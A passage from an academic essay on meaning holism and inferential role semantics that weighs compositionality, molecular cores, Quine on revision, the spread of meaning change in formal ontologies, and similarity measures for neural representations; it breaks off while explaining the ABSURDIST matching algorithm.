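Fodor and Lepore's *Brandom Beleaguered* (2007) had already set a condition that rules out this version, which Brandom published in 2008. They require that, apart from idioms, there be an algorithm that yields the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its own constituents. Speakers don't have to look at apples to learn what "Apples are red" means, they say, only to learn whether it is true.

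It isn't clear that anyone has to accept such a strict condition. Werning argues in *Right and Wrong Reasons for Compositionality* that some productive languages, in which speakers can form endlessly many sentences, can't be interpreted compositionally. If so, people's ability to understand new sentences doesn't prove that meaning is compositional. A compositional language might still be easier to learn, but Fodor and Lepore need the stronger claim that our language must be compositional.

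### If some inferences count, do all of them?

A role theorist could avoid the "brown cow" problem by counting only analytic inferences. These compose, since "brown cow" gets the inference to "animal" from "cow". Fodor and Lepore agree that this would remove the conflict, but it means giving up the third claim of the triad. Compositionality supports counting an inference as analytic only when it goes from a phrase to one of its parts, such as from "brown cow" to "brown". It gives no reason to treat "animal" as part of the meaning of "cow" and "dangerous if brown" as just a belief about cows. They think a graded distinction wouldn't be enough either, because people would then only "sort of" understand new sentences.

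Block adds that the traditional analytic truths are too few to be much use. "Cats are grown-up kittens" has the same pattern as "Dogs are grown-up puppies", so such truths don't distinguish cats from dogs.

Without an analytic/synthetic distinction, it can look as if there is nowhere to stop. This is the usual argument from role semantics to holism, with its hidden step written out as the third line:

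1. Some of an expression's inferences are part of its meaning.
2. There is no principled distinction between the inferences that are part of its meaning and those that aren't.
3. If there is no principled distinction between the inferences that count and those that don't, then either all of them count or none of them does.
4. So all of an expression's inferences are part of its meaning.

Fodor and Lepore themselves call the hidden step a slippery slope argument, and say that such arguments are notorious for leading from true premises to false conclusions. For example, there is no principled height at which a hill becomes a mountain, but it doesn't follow that Everest isn't a mountain or that a mound in the garden is one.

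However, Fodor and Lepore say that by "unprincipled" they mean that no inference is valid by meaning alone, not that the distinction is vague. If only analytic inferences can be part of a meaning, and there aren't any, then no inference is part of any meaning and the first line is false. Fodor and Lepore draw this conclusion themselves. The second line is false if the analytic/synthetic distinction is sound, and the first is false if it isn't, so role semantics never leads to holism. They can therefore use either of their two objections, but not both together, because the instability argument needs a role theory that leads to holism, and if the compositionality argument is right, there is no such theory.

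Fodor and Lepore's objection assumes that only analytic inferences can help to fix a meaning. Boghossian (1993), in *Does an Inferential Role Semantics Rest Upon a Mistake?*, rejects this assumption. Suppose that nobody can mean dog by "dog" unless they are prepared to infer "x is an animal" from "x is a dog". Then anyone who means dog by "dog" has to treat the inference as valid, but it doesn't follow that the inference is valid, let alone that it is valid by meaning alone. So a role theorist can agree with Quine that there are no analytic inferences and still hold that some inferences help to fix meaning and others don't.

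Block also thinks that an inference can fix a meaning without being analytic, but only for narrow content. People on another planet might use "water" as we do, while most of the things they call "liquid" are slippery, grainy solids. Their sentence "Water is a liquid" could then have the same narrow content as ours and yet be false. Boghossian thinks the point holds for both narrow and wide content, and his argument is simpler because it doesn't rely on an imagined planet.

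Boghossian also argues that Fodor and Lepore can't deny that there are analytic inferences. If there are facts about what words mean, there are facts about whether two words mean the same thing, and when they do, the inference from one to the other is valid because of their meaning. Fodor and Lepore accept this in their book. On a simple causal theory, if a speaker says both "dog" and "shmog" in response to exactly the same things, "Whatever is a dog is a shmog" is analytic for that speaker. Elsewhere in the book, they credit Quine with the weaker result that nobody can know analytic truths a priori (without relying on evidence). But role theorists don't need that kind of knowledge, because their theory is about which inferences fix meanings, not how anyone knows those inferences are valid.

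According to Boghossian, Fodor and Lepore replied that by "analytic" they had meant an inference that a person must accept for their words to mean what they do. On that definition, saying that there are no analytic inferences is the same as saying that role semantics is false, so, as Boghossian remarks, the argument doesn't need the brown cow example.

So the lack of a principled line between inferences that count toward meaning and those that don't doesn't imply that all of them count. But Boghossian, who thinks only a non-holistic role theory is plausible, says nobody has come close to specifying which inferences such a theory should count. In *Brandom's Burdens*, Fodor and Lepore ask every role theorist "Which inferences?", and the question is fair. They grant in their 2007 reply that a workable molecularism would solve many of role theory's problems.

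### What atomism costs

Fodor and Lepore don't claim to have a solution. They see only two ways to keep compositionality, which are to restore the analytic/synthetic distinction or to stop explaining meaning by role. Anyone who agrees with Quine has to take the second. Unless someone invents a new kind of semantics, that means returning to atomism, which explains meaning by causal connections between words and things. Fodor and Lepore say they aren't urging anyone to do this, but atomism is the position their arguments threaten least. If atomism is right, the warden could learn anything about parasites without changing what "fox" means.

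Atomism also has a good practical record. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, semanticists who assign to "dog" something like the set of dogs have made noticeably more progress than those who assign it a set of inferences.

The most serious difficulty for atomism is explaining error. Suppose "fox" means whatever causes the warden to say "fox". At dusk, a small brown dog sometimes does. Then "fox" means "fox or small brown dog at dusk", and the warden's apparent mistake was correct. Some atomists count only what causes the word in good conditions, or only what caused it while the speaker was learning it. Fodor's own proposal relies on an asymmetry. Dogs cause the warden to say "fox" only because foxes do, whereas foxes would still cause it if dogs didn't. According to the encyclopedia, none of these proposals convincingly keeps apparent mistakes out of a word's meaning. Some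 critics think a successful proposal would have to mention the speaker's other beliefs, in which case it would no longer be atomistic.

Atomism's other difficulty is with words like "unless" and "of". If an atomist explains those by their inferential roles and words like "fox" by their causal connections, then explaining the content of the goal "Protect the vixens unless they carry rabies" takes two theories, one of which atomism was supposed to replace.

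Fodor and Lepore raise another problem for atomism. If the only semantic relations are between words and the world, as atomists hold, linguists have nothing to study when they ask how the meaning of "kill" is related to the meaning of "die". Frege's problem about the Morning Star and the Evening Star also returns. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn later defended a purely causal theory of this kind. Piattelli-Palmarini (2020) rejects it as a semantics without meanings in *Minds with meanings (pace Fodor and Pylyshyn)*.

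### Which argument matters when a world model changes?

The compositionality argument has little to do with whether contents stay the same when an agent revises its world model, since the agent's thoughts could be compositional both before and after the revision and still differ in content. The argument does set a standard for any theory of what the agent values, because whatever gives "protect" and "vixen" their contents must also explain the content of new goals that contain them.

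The instability argument does apply to such an agent, because some of its consequences involve only one thinker. Suppose the warden decides that foxes do more harm than good, and no longer wants to protect them. We would normally say the warden has turned against an old goal. But if meaning depends on the whole role and changes whenever the role does, the goal the warden now rejects isn't the one the warden used to have. On the same assumptions, planning is affected too, because the warden forms new beliefs about vixens and fences on the way from "Protect the vixens" to "Mend the north fence". By the end of the plan, "Protect the vixens" no longer states the goal that the plan was meant to serve.

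The consequences of small revisions like these are hard to believe, which is a good reason to reject any theory that leads to them. They are easier to believe when the revision is large. Brandom has suggested that every new law of nature changes our concepts. Fodor and Lepore reply that the people who discovered the specific gravity of water surely discovered something about water, not something else. In the same passage they allow, without believing it, that laws might define some very theoretical concepts. The obvious candidates would be "force", "mass" and the "principle" of the phlogiston chemists. It is absurd that seeing a squirrel eat an egg should change what someone means by "Australia", but not that chemists changed what they meant by "principle" when they gave up phlogiston. A role theorist who wants to accept the second change without the first has to find a way to count only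 some inferences toward meaning.

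## Can a few inferences fix a meaning while the rest change?

Molecularists say that a few inferences can fix a word's meaning while the rest change. If the privileged inferences, or core, of "vixen" are just those to "female" and to "fox", the warden can spend ten years learning about parasites, poultry and dens and still mean the same thing by "vixen". This fits the ordinary idea that people can learn about foxes without changing what they are talking about. The hard part is saying which inferences belong to the core and why.

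### Ways of choosing the core

Michael Dummett argues for a core from the fact that children learn a language a piece at a time. If the meaning of each word depended on the whole language, a child couldn't know what "fox" means before mastering "parasite" and "Australia". Holists can reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that there is no one language to learn, and that the child masters a small personal language, then a slightly larger one, and so on. But then the child and the parents never mean the same thing by "fox", and it is hard to see how the parents teach the child anything. So Dummett has a good reason to think that some learnable fragment of language is enough to fix a word's meaning, but his argument doesn't establish which fragment.

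Christopher Peacocke chooses the core inferences by how they strike the thinker. Each concept has what he calls a possession condition, which states what it takes to have that concept. His condition for "and" uses the same inferences as Harman's account. Conjunction is the concept C that a thinker can have only if they find all inferences from P and Q to C(P, Q), and from C(P, Q) to P and to Q, primitively compelling because of their form.

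"Primitively compelling" means that the thinker doesn't reach the inference through another inference, or treat its correctness as depending on anything else. The clause about form excludes someone who accepts a few examples because a teacher said so. Boghossian (1996) defended a related view, that we give logical words their meanings by deciding that certain inferences are to be valid.

This works less well outside logic, because people find all sorts of things compelling. Georges Rey's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) gives the example of the mathematician John Nash, who said his delusions about supernatural beings came to him in the same way as his mathematical ideas. We can't tell from how compelling an inference feels whether it comes from the meaning of a word or from a firm conviction.

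Paul Horwich looks instead for the uses of a word that explain its other uses. People call blood, roses and stop signs "red" because they apply the word to things that look a certain way in good light, not the other way round. Applying "red" to things that look that way is therefore the basic use, and it fixes the word's meaning. The basic use of "and" is its use in the inferences above.

Explanation alone, however, counts too many uses as fixing a word's meaning. We say "lobbying" because politicians used to meet petitioners in the lobbies of buildings, but the word no longer has anything to do with buildings. Rey suggests also asking whether a use still depends on the one that explains it. We could still talk about the eye of a needle if "eye" stopped referring to the eyes of animals, but we call part of a drawing an "eye" only because the word refers to real ones.

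Michael Devitt starts from what we need meanings for. We use them to explain behaviour, such as why someone is drinking from a glass filled at the tap, and to learn about the world from what people think and say, as when we learn from the drinker that the glass contains water. According to *Non-holistic Meaning Anatomism and the No-Principled-Basis Consideration* (Yen, 2017), Devitt takes a word's meaning to be its property of referring to something in a certain way. An inference therefore belongs to the core only if it helps to determine what the word refers to. The inference from "bachelor" to "unmarried" does this, unlike the one from "bachelor" to "frustrated".

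Fodor and Lepore doubted that anyone could find a suitable criterion for which inferences fix a meaning. Devitt (1995), in *A Case for Semantic Localism*, quotes their suggestion that it might be the length of an inference, or whether it occurs on a Tuesday. Devitt's answer, whether the inference helps determine reference, is clearly a better criterion. Yen agrees that it is principled, but argues that Devitt hasn't given holists a reason to adopt it. One of Devitt's arguments assumes that meanings consist entirely of properties that determine reference, which a holist who identifies meaning with the whole role will reject.

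Yen also argues that an inference can help determine a word's meaning even if dropping it would leave that meaning unchanged. In Jackman's analogy, a quiz mark counts towards a final grade even when changing the mark would leave the grade the same. Similarly, someone could stop inferring "frustrated" from "bachelor" without changing what they mean by "bachelor", but this doesn't show that the inference plays no part in determining the meaning. The stability of ordinary meanings is therefore no evidence for molecularism over moderate holism, and molecularists need an independent reason for counting some inferences and not others as determining meaning.

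### Quine on revision

Quine's arguments threaten every one of these proposals. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) compares all our knowledge to a field of force that meets experience only at its edges. When an experience conflicts with what we believe, we can choose what to give up. We can keep any statement if we change enough of the others, even if we have to plead hallucination or alter the laws of logic. We could also have reason to give up any statement. Some people had already proposed dropping the law of excluded middle, on which every statement or its negation is true, to simplify quantum mechanics. Quine saw no difference in principle between this and the move from Newton to Einstein.

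Making a statement true by definition doesn't protect it from revision either. If Newton had explicitly defined "force" by F = ma, later physicists would still have kept or dropped the equation according to how well the whole theory worked. In a passage added to a later version of the paper, Quine says that asking which truths of a language are its postulates is like asking which points in Ohio are starting points, since any of them can be, depending on the journey.

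Molecularists can accept part of this. They can agree that people can give up a core inference, as long as anyone who does so ends up with a different concept. They can't accept Quine's further claim that nothing distinguishes giving up a core inference from giving up a very firm belief. If he is right, there is no fact about whether the warden has changed concepts or only changed beliefs.

Quine's explanation of why some sentences seem true by meaning alone is inadequate. He proposed that they are central to our system of beliefs, so we would be very reluctant to give them up. But a sentence can often be central without seeming true by meaning, or the reverse. "There have been black dogs" is about as secure as a belief can be, and nobody thinks it follows from the meaning of "dog". "A fortnight is two weeks" does seem true by meaning, although hardly anything depends on it. Centrality also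 doesn't explain the difference between two revisions that Rey contrasts, which any theory of language should explain. If doctors adopt a better test for polio, nobody thinks that "polio" has a new meaning, but if someone proposes calling unmarried women "bachelors", everybody can see that this would change the word's meaning.

### A core that is hard to find

Rey replies to Quine that there may be a real core that people can't easily inspect. Philosophers used to call a claim a priori if someone could be justified in believing it without relying on experience, but Quine and many of his contemporaries came to use the term instead for claims that no experience could lead us to revise. People can reject a sentence that is true by meaning, because evidence can mislead them about meaning as it can about anything else.

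Hilary Putnam's best-known example is "Cats are animals". Suppose we discovered that the things we call cats are robots controlled from Mars. We might well say that cats had turned out not to be animals. Many philosophers conclude that "Cats are animals" was never true simply because of what it means. Rey thinks that what we would say isn't decisive, because many things besides meaning affect which sentences people accept. The facts that fix meaning may lie deeper in the mind, and finding them would take linguistics and psychology.

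This is a good reply to the argument from revision, but if the core is hidden, thinkers can't find out by reflection whether their own concepts have changed. Rey describes a case before the Ontario Supreme Court about whether the law could limit marriage to heterosexual couples. The two sides submitted statements from philosophers who disagreed about whether the meaning of "marriage" was tied to heterosexuality. If Rey is right, there may be a fact about who was correct, but the philosophers couldn't establish it by reflecting on the word.

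The reply also shows only that a word could have a core, and Rey doubts that every word does. A small set of uses seems unlikely to explain all the others for "number", "positron", "space" or "biological species". We learn and revise such terms together, and over time physicists or biologists may change any of the claims that involve them. Molecularism is therefore most plausible for words like "bachelor" and "fortnight", which changes of theory hardly affect, and least plausible for the words they affect most.

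### Cats, dogs and people who doubt the core

Words for natural kinds, such as animals and substances, cause trouble even when nobody is revising a theory. Block complained that traditional analytic truths can't distinguish "cat" from "dog". "Nothing is both a cat and a dog" doesn't help, since both words play the same role in it. "Cats are feline" and "Dogs are canine" help only if something else distinguishes "feline" from "canine".

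An obvious remedy is to add what the animals look like. Block replies that it would be hard to justify including the look of a dog while excluding the inference from "dog" to "barks" because it isn't analytic. The look of a dog isn't part of a definition either. But this is a problem only for someone who wants every inference in the core to be analytic. Boghossian denies that an inference has to be analytic to help fix a meaning, and a molecularist who agrees can put looks, barking or both into the core of "dog". Devitt can appeal instead to causal links to actual dogs, which he thinks help fix what "dog" refers to. Both answers work, but they use more than the traditional definitions, and the first still has to be supplemented with an explanation of why barking is in the core and chasing postmen isn't.

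The other difficulty is that someone can understand the words in almost any proposed core inference and still doubt it. Tyler Burge imagined a person who is familiar with sofas but comes to suspect that they are works of art or religious objects rather than furniture for sitting on. This suspicion is a mistake about sofas, so the person must still have the concept of a sofa.

In Timothy Williamson's example, Peter thinks that "Every vixen is a vixen" can be true only if there are some vixens, and a conspiracy theory has convinced him that there aren't any. He therefore rejects that sentence, along with "Every vixen is a female fox". His views are odd, but he speaks English fluently and can explain why he holds them. It would be strange to tell him that he doesn't know what "every" or "vixen" means.

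A follower of Peacocke can say that Peter still finds the inference compelling but overrules it, just as people still see two lines as unequal after measuring them and finding them equal. This may be true of someone who has only recently begun to doubt an inference. But Williamson points out that with enough practice Peter might lose even the inclination to make it, and he would still understand the word. Another answer is that Peter means vixen by "vixen" because he belongs to a community that uses the word that way. This seems right about Peter, but it means that his own inferences no longer fix what he means, and it doesn't help with a thinker who has no community to rely on. Rey could say that Peter's hidden core is intact despite what he says and does, which is possible but hard to test without a theory of what the core contains.

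### Letting the core vary with context

Perhaps the core inferences that fix a word's meaning vary with the situation. Akeel Bilgrami distinguishes a word's aggregate content, which depends on everything the speaker believes about the thing, from its local content, which depends only on the beliefs that matter in a particular situation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a chemist and a dentist have very different beliefs about sugar, so the word "sugar" has a different aggregate content for each of them. But when one offers the other sugar for coffee, the only beliefs that matter are that it is sweet and has a certain colour, texture and taste. They share those beliefs, so they mean the same by "sugar" in that conversation.

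On this view, no inference has to be privileged in every context, so Bilgrami doesn't need a general analytic-synthetic distinction. The view also suits explanations of behavior, since most of what the dentist knows about sugar doesn't affect how the dentist takes coffee.

Disagreement is harder to account for. Suppose the dentist says that sugar causes hyperactivity and the chemist denies it. This belief matters in their conversation and only the dentist has it, so their local contents differ and they aren't disagreeing about the same thing. Bilgrami can stipulate that local content includes only what both parties accept. Then they do disagree, but local content becomes worse at explaining behaviour, since it leaves out the belief that leads the dentist to keep sugar away from the children.

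Shared mistakes are a problem too. Suppose two people believe that all sugar comes from sugar cane, and someone asks them to name a product that comes from only one kind of plant. They answer "sugar", which is wrong because sugar also comes from beet. Yet their belief is shared and relevant, so it helps to fix what they mean, and that seems to guarantee that their answer is correct.

### How far a changed axiom spreads

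Engineers who build formal ontologies have a practical reason to care how far a change in meaning spreads. A formal ontology is a machine-readable description of a domain that lists classes, such as "disease", and states axioms about them. Biomedical researchers connect many ontologies by using the same general terms in each. If holism were true, adding a new infectious disease to one ontology could change the meaning of "disease" in all the others.

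Barton, Fabry and Ethier (2024), in *Meaning Holism and Indeterminacy of Reference in Ontologies*, worked out how far such changes spread under different definitions of meaning. They presented a short version at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2025. Their definitions rely on the difference between necessary and sufficient conditions. "Every squirrel is an animal" gives a necessary condition for being a squirrel, since nothing can be a squirrel without being an animal. It also gives a sufficient condition for being an animal. Barton and colleagues consider three definitions of the meaning of a class term:

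- Its meaning is its definition, a statement of conditions that are both necessary and sufficient.
- Its meaning is every necessary condition and every sufficient condition on it that follows from the analytic axioms. Call this the broad definition.
- Its meaning is only the necessary conditions that follow from the analytic axioms, including any that are also sufficient but excluding trivial ones, such as "Every squirrel is a squirrel or a koala". Call this the narrow definition.

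Many terms in real ontologies have no definition, so the other two are needed. An ontology's builders decide which axioms are analytic and label them. For people who reject the analytic/synthetic distinction, Barton and colleagues also define broad and narrow inferential roles, which work the same way but use all the axioms.

Suppose an ontology contains only the axiom "Every squirrel is an animal", and we add one more analytic axiom. The table shows which terms change meaning.

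| New axiom | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
| Every koala is an animal | koala, animal | koala |
| Every black squirrel is a squirrel | black squirrel, squirrel, animal | black squirrel |
| Every animal is a living thing | living thing, animal, squirrel | animal, squirrel |
| No squirrel is a building | squirrel, building | squirrel, building |

Even on the broad definition, the axiom about koalas doesn't affect "squirrel", contrary to what the argument from squirrels to Australia would suggest. "Koala" and "squirrel" are both connected to "animal", but the axiom implies nothing new about what it takes to be a squirrel.

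Strictly speaking, the claim that every koala is an animal does give us a new sufficient condition for being a squirrel, namely being a koala that isn't an animal. Given the claim, nothing meets this condition, so it is trivially true that everything that meets it is a squirrel. The condition resembles the strange suppositions that allowed one new fact to change nearly all of Field's probabilistic roles. The result about koalas and squirrels therefore holds only if we ignore empty consequences of this kind.

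The narrow definition further limits how far changes in meaning spread, because necessary conditions pass from general classes to more specific ones and usually not the other way. Whatever is true of all animals is true of all squirrels, so a new axiom about animals changes the meaning of "squirrel". Adding a new kind of squirrel doesn't add a condition that every squirrel must meet, so "squirrel" and "animal" keep their meanings. For the same reason, engineers can add new diseases without changing the meaning of "disease".

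There are exceptions. "No squirrel is a building" changes both terms, because it also means that no building is a squirrel. If every pet in an ontology is a cat or a dog, adding that all cats and dogs need vaccinating gives "pet" a new necessary condition.

Most of this containment doesn't depend on the analytic/synthetic distinction, since the narrow inferential role counts every axiom and still limits the spread in the same way. This is the most useful result for a role theorist, because it shows that even someone who agrees with Quine in rejecting the distinction can stop one change from reaching everything. But many meanings still change when a very general term is revised, as often happens when a theory changes. Revising "living thing", for example, would alter the meaning of every animal and plant term below it.

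Labelling axioms as analytic gives more protection, but the label has to affect how the axioms are treated. Quine objected that the "semantical rules" listed for artificial languages had nothing in common except the heading at the top of the page. Barton and colleagues use the label to decide which axiom to reject when a counterexample turns up. They borrow Quine's example of creatures with hearts and creatures with kidneys, which are supposed to be the same creatures, and define "VH" as a vertebrate with a heart. They add a separate axiom, labelled synthetic, that the VHs are exactly the vertebrates with a kidney. If a zoologist then finds a vertebrate with a kidney and no heart, the labels determine that the animal isn't a VH and that the axiom about kidneys is false.

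So the labels record a decision about which axiom to keep, and engineers can follow it. The distinction is real enough within an ontology whose builders have made such decisions, but this doesn't show that the same kind of distinction exists among a person's beliefs, which nobody has labelled.

Barton and colleagues also use the separation of terms from labels to deal with Putnam's robot cats. Suppose term C_001 has the label "Cat" and a definition on which cats are animals that meow. If the things we call cats turn out to be robots, engineers can leave C_001 unchanged, though nothing on Earth falls under it. They then create C_002 for robots that meow and move the label "Cat" to the new term. People can still say that their pets are cats, although the word now goes with a different term. In general, Barton and colleagues recommend introducing a new term and leaving the old one alone when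 a change would affect other people's ontologies.

### What survives a change of theory

If a concept's meaning is fixed by a few core inferences, it survives a change of theory exactly when those inferences remain and keep their own contents. A new meaning for "fox" would therefore still change the meaning of "vixen", because the inference from "vixen" to "fox" is in the core of "vixen". But the change would spread only to concepts whose cores are linked to "fox", directly or through other cores.

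Whether a particular meaning survives therefore depends on what we put in the core. For Newton's followers, a body of mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy ½mv². In Einstein's theory of special relativity, its kinetic energy is

mc²(1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1),

where c is the speed of light. At everyday speeds the two formulas give almost the same result, but at half the speed of light Einstein's gives about 24% more. If the old formula belongs to the core of "kinetic energy", Einstein introduced a new concept under an old name. If the core says only that kinetic energy is the energy a body has because of its motion, the concept survived and physicists learned that they had been using the wrong formula. Putnam used this case to support Quine's view that definitions have no special protection. A molecularist needs a reason for choosing one core over the other that doesn't depend on already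 knowing whether the meaning changed.

Phlogiston seems to be a clearer case, since chemists gave up nearly everything they used to believe about it. But if that destroyed the concept, what do modern chemists deny when they say there is no phlogiston? In 2003 Boghossian used a device of Rudolf Carnap's that helps here. It divides a theory into two parts:

- Something plays the role that the theory describes.
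- If anything plays that role, phlogiston does.

Only the conditional belongs to the core. The first part is an ordinary claim about the world, and chemists now reject it. They can still accept the conditional, which lets them keep the concept and use it to say that phlogiston doesn't exist. On this account a thinker can abandon a theory completely without losing its concepts. Altering the role in the conditional would change the concept, and to know when that has happened we have to know how much of the old theory the role includes.

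The same question arises for the warden who learns that the valley has two species of fox. If the core of "fox" includes belonging to a single species, the word has to change its meaning or turn out to refer to nothing. If the core includes only what foxes look like and how they behave, the discovery is another fact about foxes. Even a complete list of core inferences would show only whether the meaning had changed, not by how much. If the list had four inferences, "fox" would get a new meaning whether the warden gave up one or all four.

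## Can two meanings be more or less the same?

Many holists reply that the instability argument demands too much by requiring sameness of meaning. Gilbert Harman in 1973 and Ned Block in 1986 both proposed replacing sameness with similarity, which comes in degrees. Brigandt (2004) points out in *Holism, Concept Individuation, and Conceptual Change* that critics nevertheless tend to treat them as if they thought any change of role produced a wholly new meaning. On the similarity view, the warden who learns about the parasite means almost what they used to mean by "fox", and the meaning changes somewhat more for the warden who discovers a second species. Ann, who once said that rattling snakes are dangerous and now denies it, has rejected something very close to what she used to accept, which for most purposes is all we mean by a change of mind.

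### One concept, many roles

Harman and Block replace sameness of meaning with similarity, whereas Brigandt uses similarity to define sameness. On his account, two people have the same concept if the total roles they give a word are similar enough, so one concept can cover many different roles. This is a moderate holism like Jackman's, but Brigandt's many-to-one function relies on similarity, whereas the one in Jackman's example relied on reference.

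Saying that two meanings are "similar enough" requires a cut-off, and Brigandt denies that there is one right place to put it. He compares the problem to distinguishing dialects from languages. Linguists start with how individuals speak and find that the variation falls into clusters. They call some clusters dialects and others languages, though no principle separates the two. The clusters are real, and linguists can defend each boundary they choose by explaining what they want it for.

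Brigandt's main case is the word "gene" in the decades before molecular biology. A historian who wants to know what progress molecular genetics made can reasonably attribute one concept to all the earlier, Mendelian geneticists, on which a gene is whatever parents pass on that accounts for the patterns of inheritance seen in breeding experiments. Some of these geneticists thought a gene was a definite part of a chromosome, others a physiological state of the cell or an abstract entity, but the historian ignores those beliefs for this purpose. The molecular concept includes how the structure of DNA interacts with other molecules to make its products. With the older concept, biologists could explain why a mutant differed from a normal fly, but not how a gene produces a trait.

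Now suppose the historian wants to know why different groups ran different experiments. Their beliefs about what genes were made of largely explain this, so the historian has to distinguish several Mendelian concepts. Some geneticists moved from one of these concepts to another during their careers. It is therefore correct to say that the same scientist's word "gene" expresses both a broad concept and a narrow one at the same time.

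It doesn't matter much if a historian's answer depends on what the historian wants to explain, but this dependence matters more when the concept is part of a goal. The warden's employers want to know which animals will get the fences, so if they ask whether the warden still has the goal they are paying for, "that depends on what you want to explain" isn't much help.

### The circularity charge

Fodor and Lepore's objection is that a holist can't say what the similarity consists in. The obvious answer is that two roles are similar if they share most of their inferences. But that answer leads to trouble quickly:

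1. Two people's roles for a word are similar if they share most of the inferences in which it occurs.
2. Two people share an inference only if they have the same concepts in its premise and conclusion.
3. According to holism, two people who differ in any belief have no concepts in common.
4. So they share no inferences, and their roles aren't similar.

Fodor put the point as a dilemma in a 1998 passage that Goldstone and Rogosky quote at length in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems* (2002). You and I agree about some things to do with George Washington and disagree about others. If the beliefs we agree on are literally the same, the holist has relied on sameness of content after all. If they are only similar, the holist's account of similarity of content is circular, because it already relies on that notion.

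Becker made the same argument independently that year, using the example of dogs. If holism is true, two people who both infer "animal" from "dog" have different concepts of an animal, so they make different inferences. Brigandt (2004), in *Conceptual Role Semantics, the Theory Theory, and Conceptual Change*, answers that a role consists of relations between words, and both people do move from the word "dog" to the word "animal". This avoids the circularity but makes similarity depend on spelling. An American's "football" and an English person's would count as closer in meaning than they are, and "dog" couldn't be compared with "chien" at all.

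A holist who accepts reference as a second factor in meaning can better explain how two meanings can be similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a married couple, whose narrow contents for "cat" are similar if most of their beliefs about cats have the same truth conditions. This explanation isn't circular, because the sameness comes from reference rather than role. But it makes similarity only as stable as reference, and it isn't available to the kind of holist Harman's critics imagine, who takes internal role to be the whole of meaning.

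Even with the circle removed, similarity has trouble explaining how people can talk to each other perfectly well when they share hardly any relevant beliefs. In the encyclopedia's example, someone who grew up in Omaha has a thousand beliefs about the city, and someone who has only heard of it has five, all of which the native shares. That is only one in two hundred of the native's beliefs, yet the two can surely discuss whether to go there. The encyclopedia suggests combining similarity with an appeal to context like Bilgrami's. That helps, but it amounts to giving most of the native's beliefs a weight of zero, and the account still has to include a reason for excluding those particular beliefs.

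### Distances between brain states

Paul Churchland tried to define similarity geometrically, by treating a concept as a position in a space with many dimensions. In a simplified version for faces, each of three dimensions measures a feature such as the width of the nose, and faces that look alike are close together. Churchland thought that people's real space for faces probably has at least twenty dimensions.

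Fodor and Lepore asked when two people have the same space. Presumably their dimensions have to be the same, but each dimension represents some property, so we still need to know when two people's representations have the same meaning. Suppose you place Nebraska on a dimension of nearness to Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. We can't use the geometry to measure how similar our concepts of Nebraska are, because it defines distances only within one space.

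Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, found a way to compare spaces without matching their dimensions. It works for artificial neural networks, whose units each take a numerical activation:

- Show both networks the same set of stimuli and record the activations each one produces.
- Within each network, calculate the distance between the activations for every pair of stimuli.
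- Calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances.

Comparing two systems of meanings is like comparing two maps of the same towns, one in miles and upside down, the other in kilometres. You can't compare the positions directly, but if the maps agree, towns that are far apart on one are far apart on the other. The two systems needn't have the same number of dimensions either.

Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the samples in four ways, analogous to the eyes of different species. The "real" encoding gave the intensity of light at twelve wavelengths as numbers from 0 to 1. The "binary" encoding wrote those intensities in binary digits, and the "Gaussian" encoding turned each into a bump of activity across five units. The "sequential" encoding gave only the sample's serial number. For each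 encoding, they trained five networks with three hidden units each, starting from different random weights. The 627 samples form 196,251 pairs, so each network has that many distances to compare.

| Networks compared | Correlation of distances between inputs | Correlation of distances in the hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Same encoding, different starting weights | 1 | above 0.87 |
| Real and Gaussian | nearly 1 | above 0.8 |
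| Binary and either of those | about 0.6 | above 0.8 |
| Sequential and any of the others | almost 0 | somewhat lower |

They also varied the number of hidden units, and again the networks reached similar internal states.

The last row is the most striking, because a serial number contains no measurement of light. But part of the agreement has a simpler explanation. The samples were numbered in order of colour, so the serial numbers carried some information about colour. The experimenters also taught every network the same five labels, and networks that have to group all the reds together will tend to give them similar activations. The method also requires knowing which activation in one network corresponds to which in the other, and we know this because the same colour sample produces both. This isn't circular, since a colour sample is a thing in the world and not a meaning. But we can't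 match activations this way for "unless" or "next year", because there is no sample of either.

Churchland thought that this work answered the challenge. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, reply that he confused two kinds of space. In a neural space, each dimension is the activity of a neuron, while in a semantic space, each dimension is a property that the thinker represents things as having. A way of comparing brain states across brains of different sizes may be useful, but it does not by itself show that similar brain states have similar contents.

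They add a counterexample. Suppose I place rocks on three dimensions, hard to soft, black to white and heavy to light. You agree with me on all three, but you also have a dimension for how alive a thing is, and you think rocks are more alive than turtles. Your space contains mine, but it would be odd to say we have similar concepts of a rock.

This is a good objection to Churchland, who wanted to compare the part of your space that matches mine. It is weaker against Laakso and Cottrell's measure, which uses all the dimensions at once. Your belief that rocks are alive changes the distance between rocks and turtles in your space, so the correlation with mine will fall if the stimuli include turtles. But it would hardly fall if the stimuli were a thousand minerals and one turtle.

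The gap between activations and contents is harder to close. A network's states may represent colours because the relations among the states resemble the relations among colours, and Townsend (2023) has extended Laakso and Cottrell's method to test accounts of this kind. Neuroscientists now use a closely related method, representational similarity analysis, to compare brains with artificial networks. It has produced contradictory findings about whether such networks process visual input as primates do. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show how these contradictions could arise if researchers draw mistaken conclusions about mechanism from the scores. So even a high correlation doesn't establish what the two systems are doing with their inputs, let alone what their states mean.

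### Matching concepts from the inside

Goldstone and Rogosky's algorithm, ABSURDIST (Aligning Between Systems Using Relations Derived Inside Systems for Translation), matches the concepts in one system to those in another. Its only input is the distances between concepts within each system, so it doesn't need shared stimuli. The two systems can belong to two people, two theories or one person at two times.

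Suppose Ann has the concepts fox, dog and hen. Ben also has three concepts, but we don't know which, so we'll call them X, Y and Z.

| Ann's concepts | Distance | Ben's concepts | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| fox and dog | 2 | X and Y | 2.1 |
| fox and hen | 7 | X and Z | 6.9 |
| dog and hen | 5 | Y and Z | 5.2 |

It is easy to see that fox goes with X, dog with Y and hen with Z. The algorithm gets there as follows.

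1. It sets up a link for every possible pairing, nine in this case, and gives each a strength close to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.
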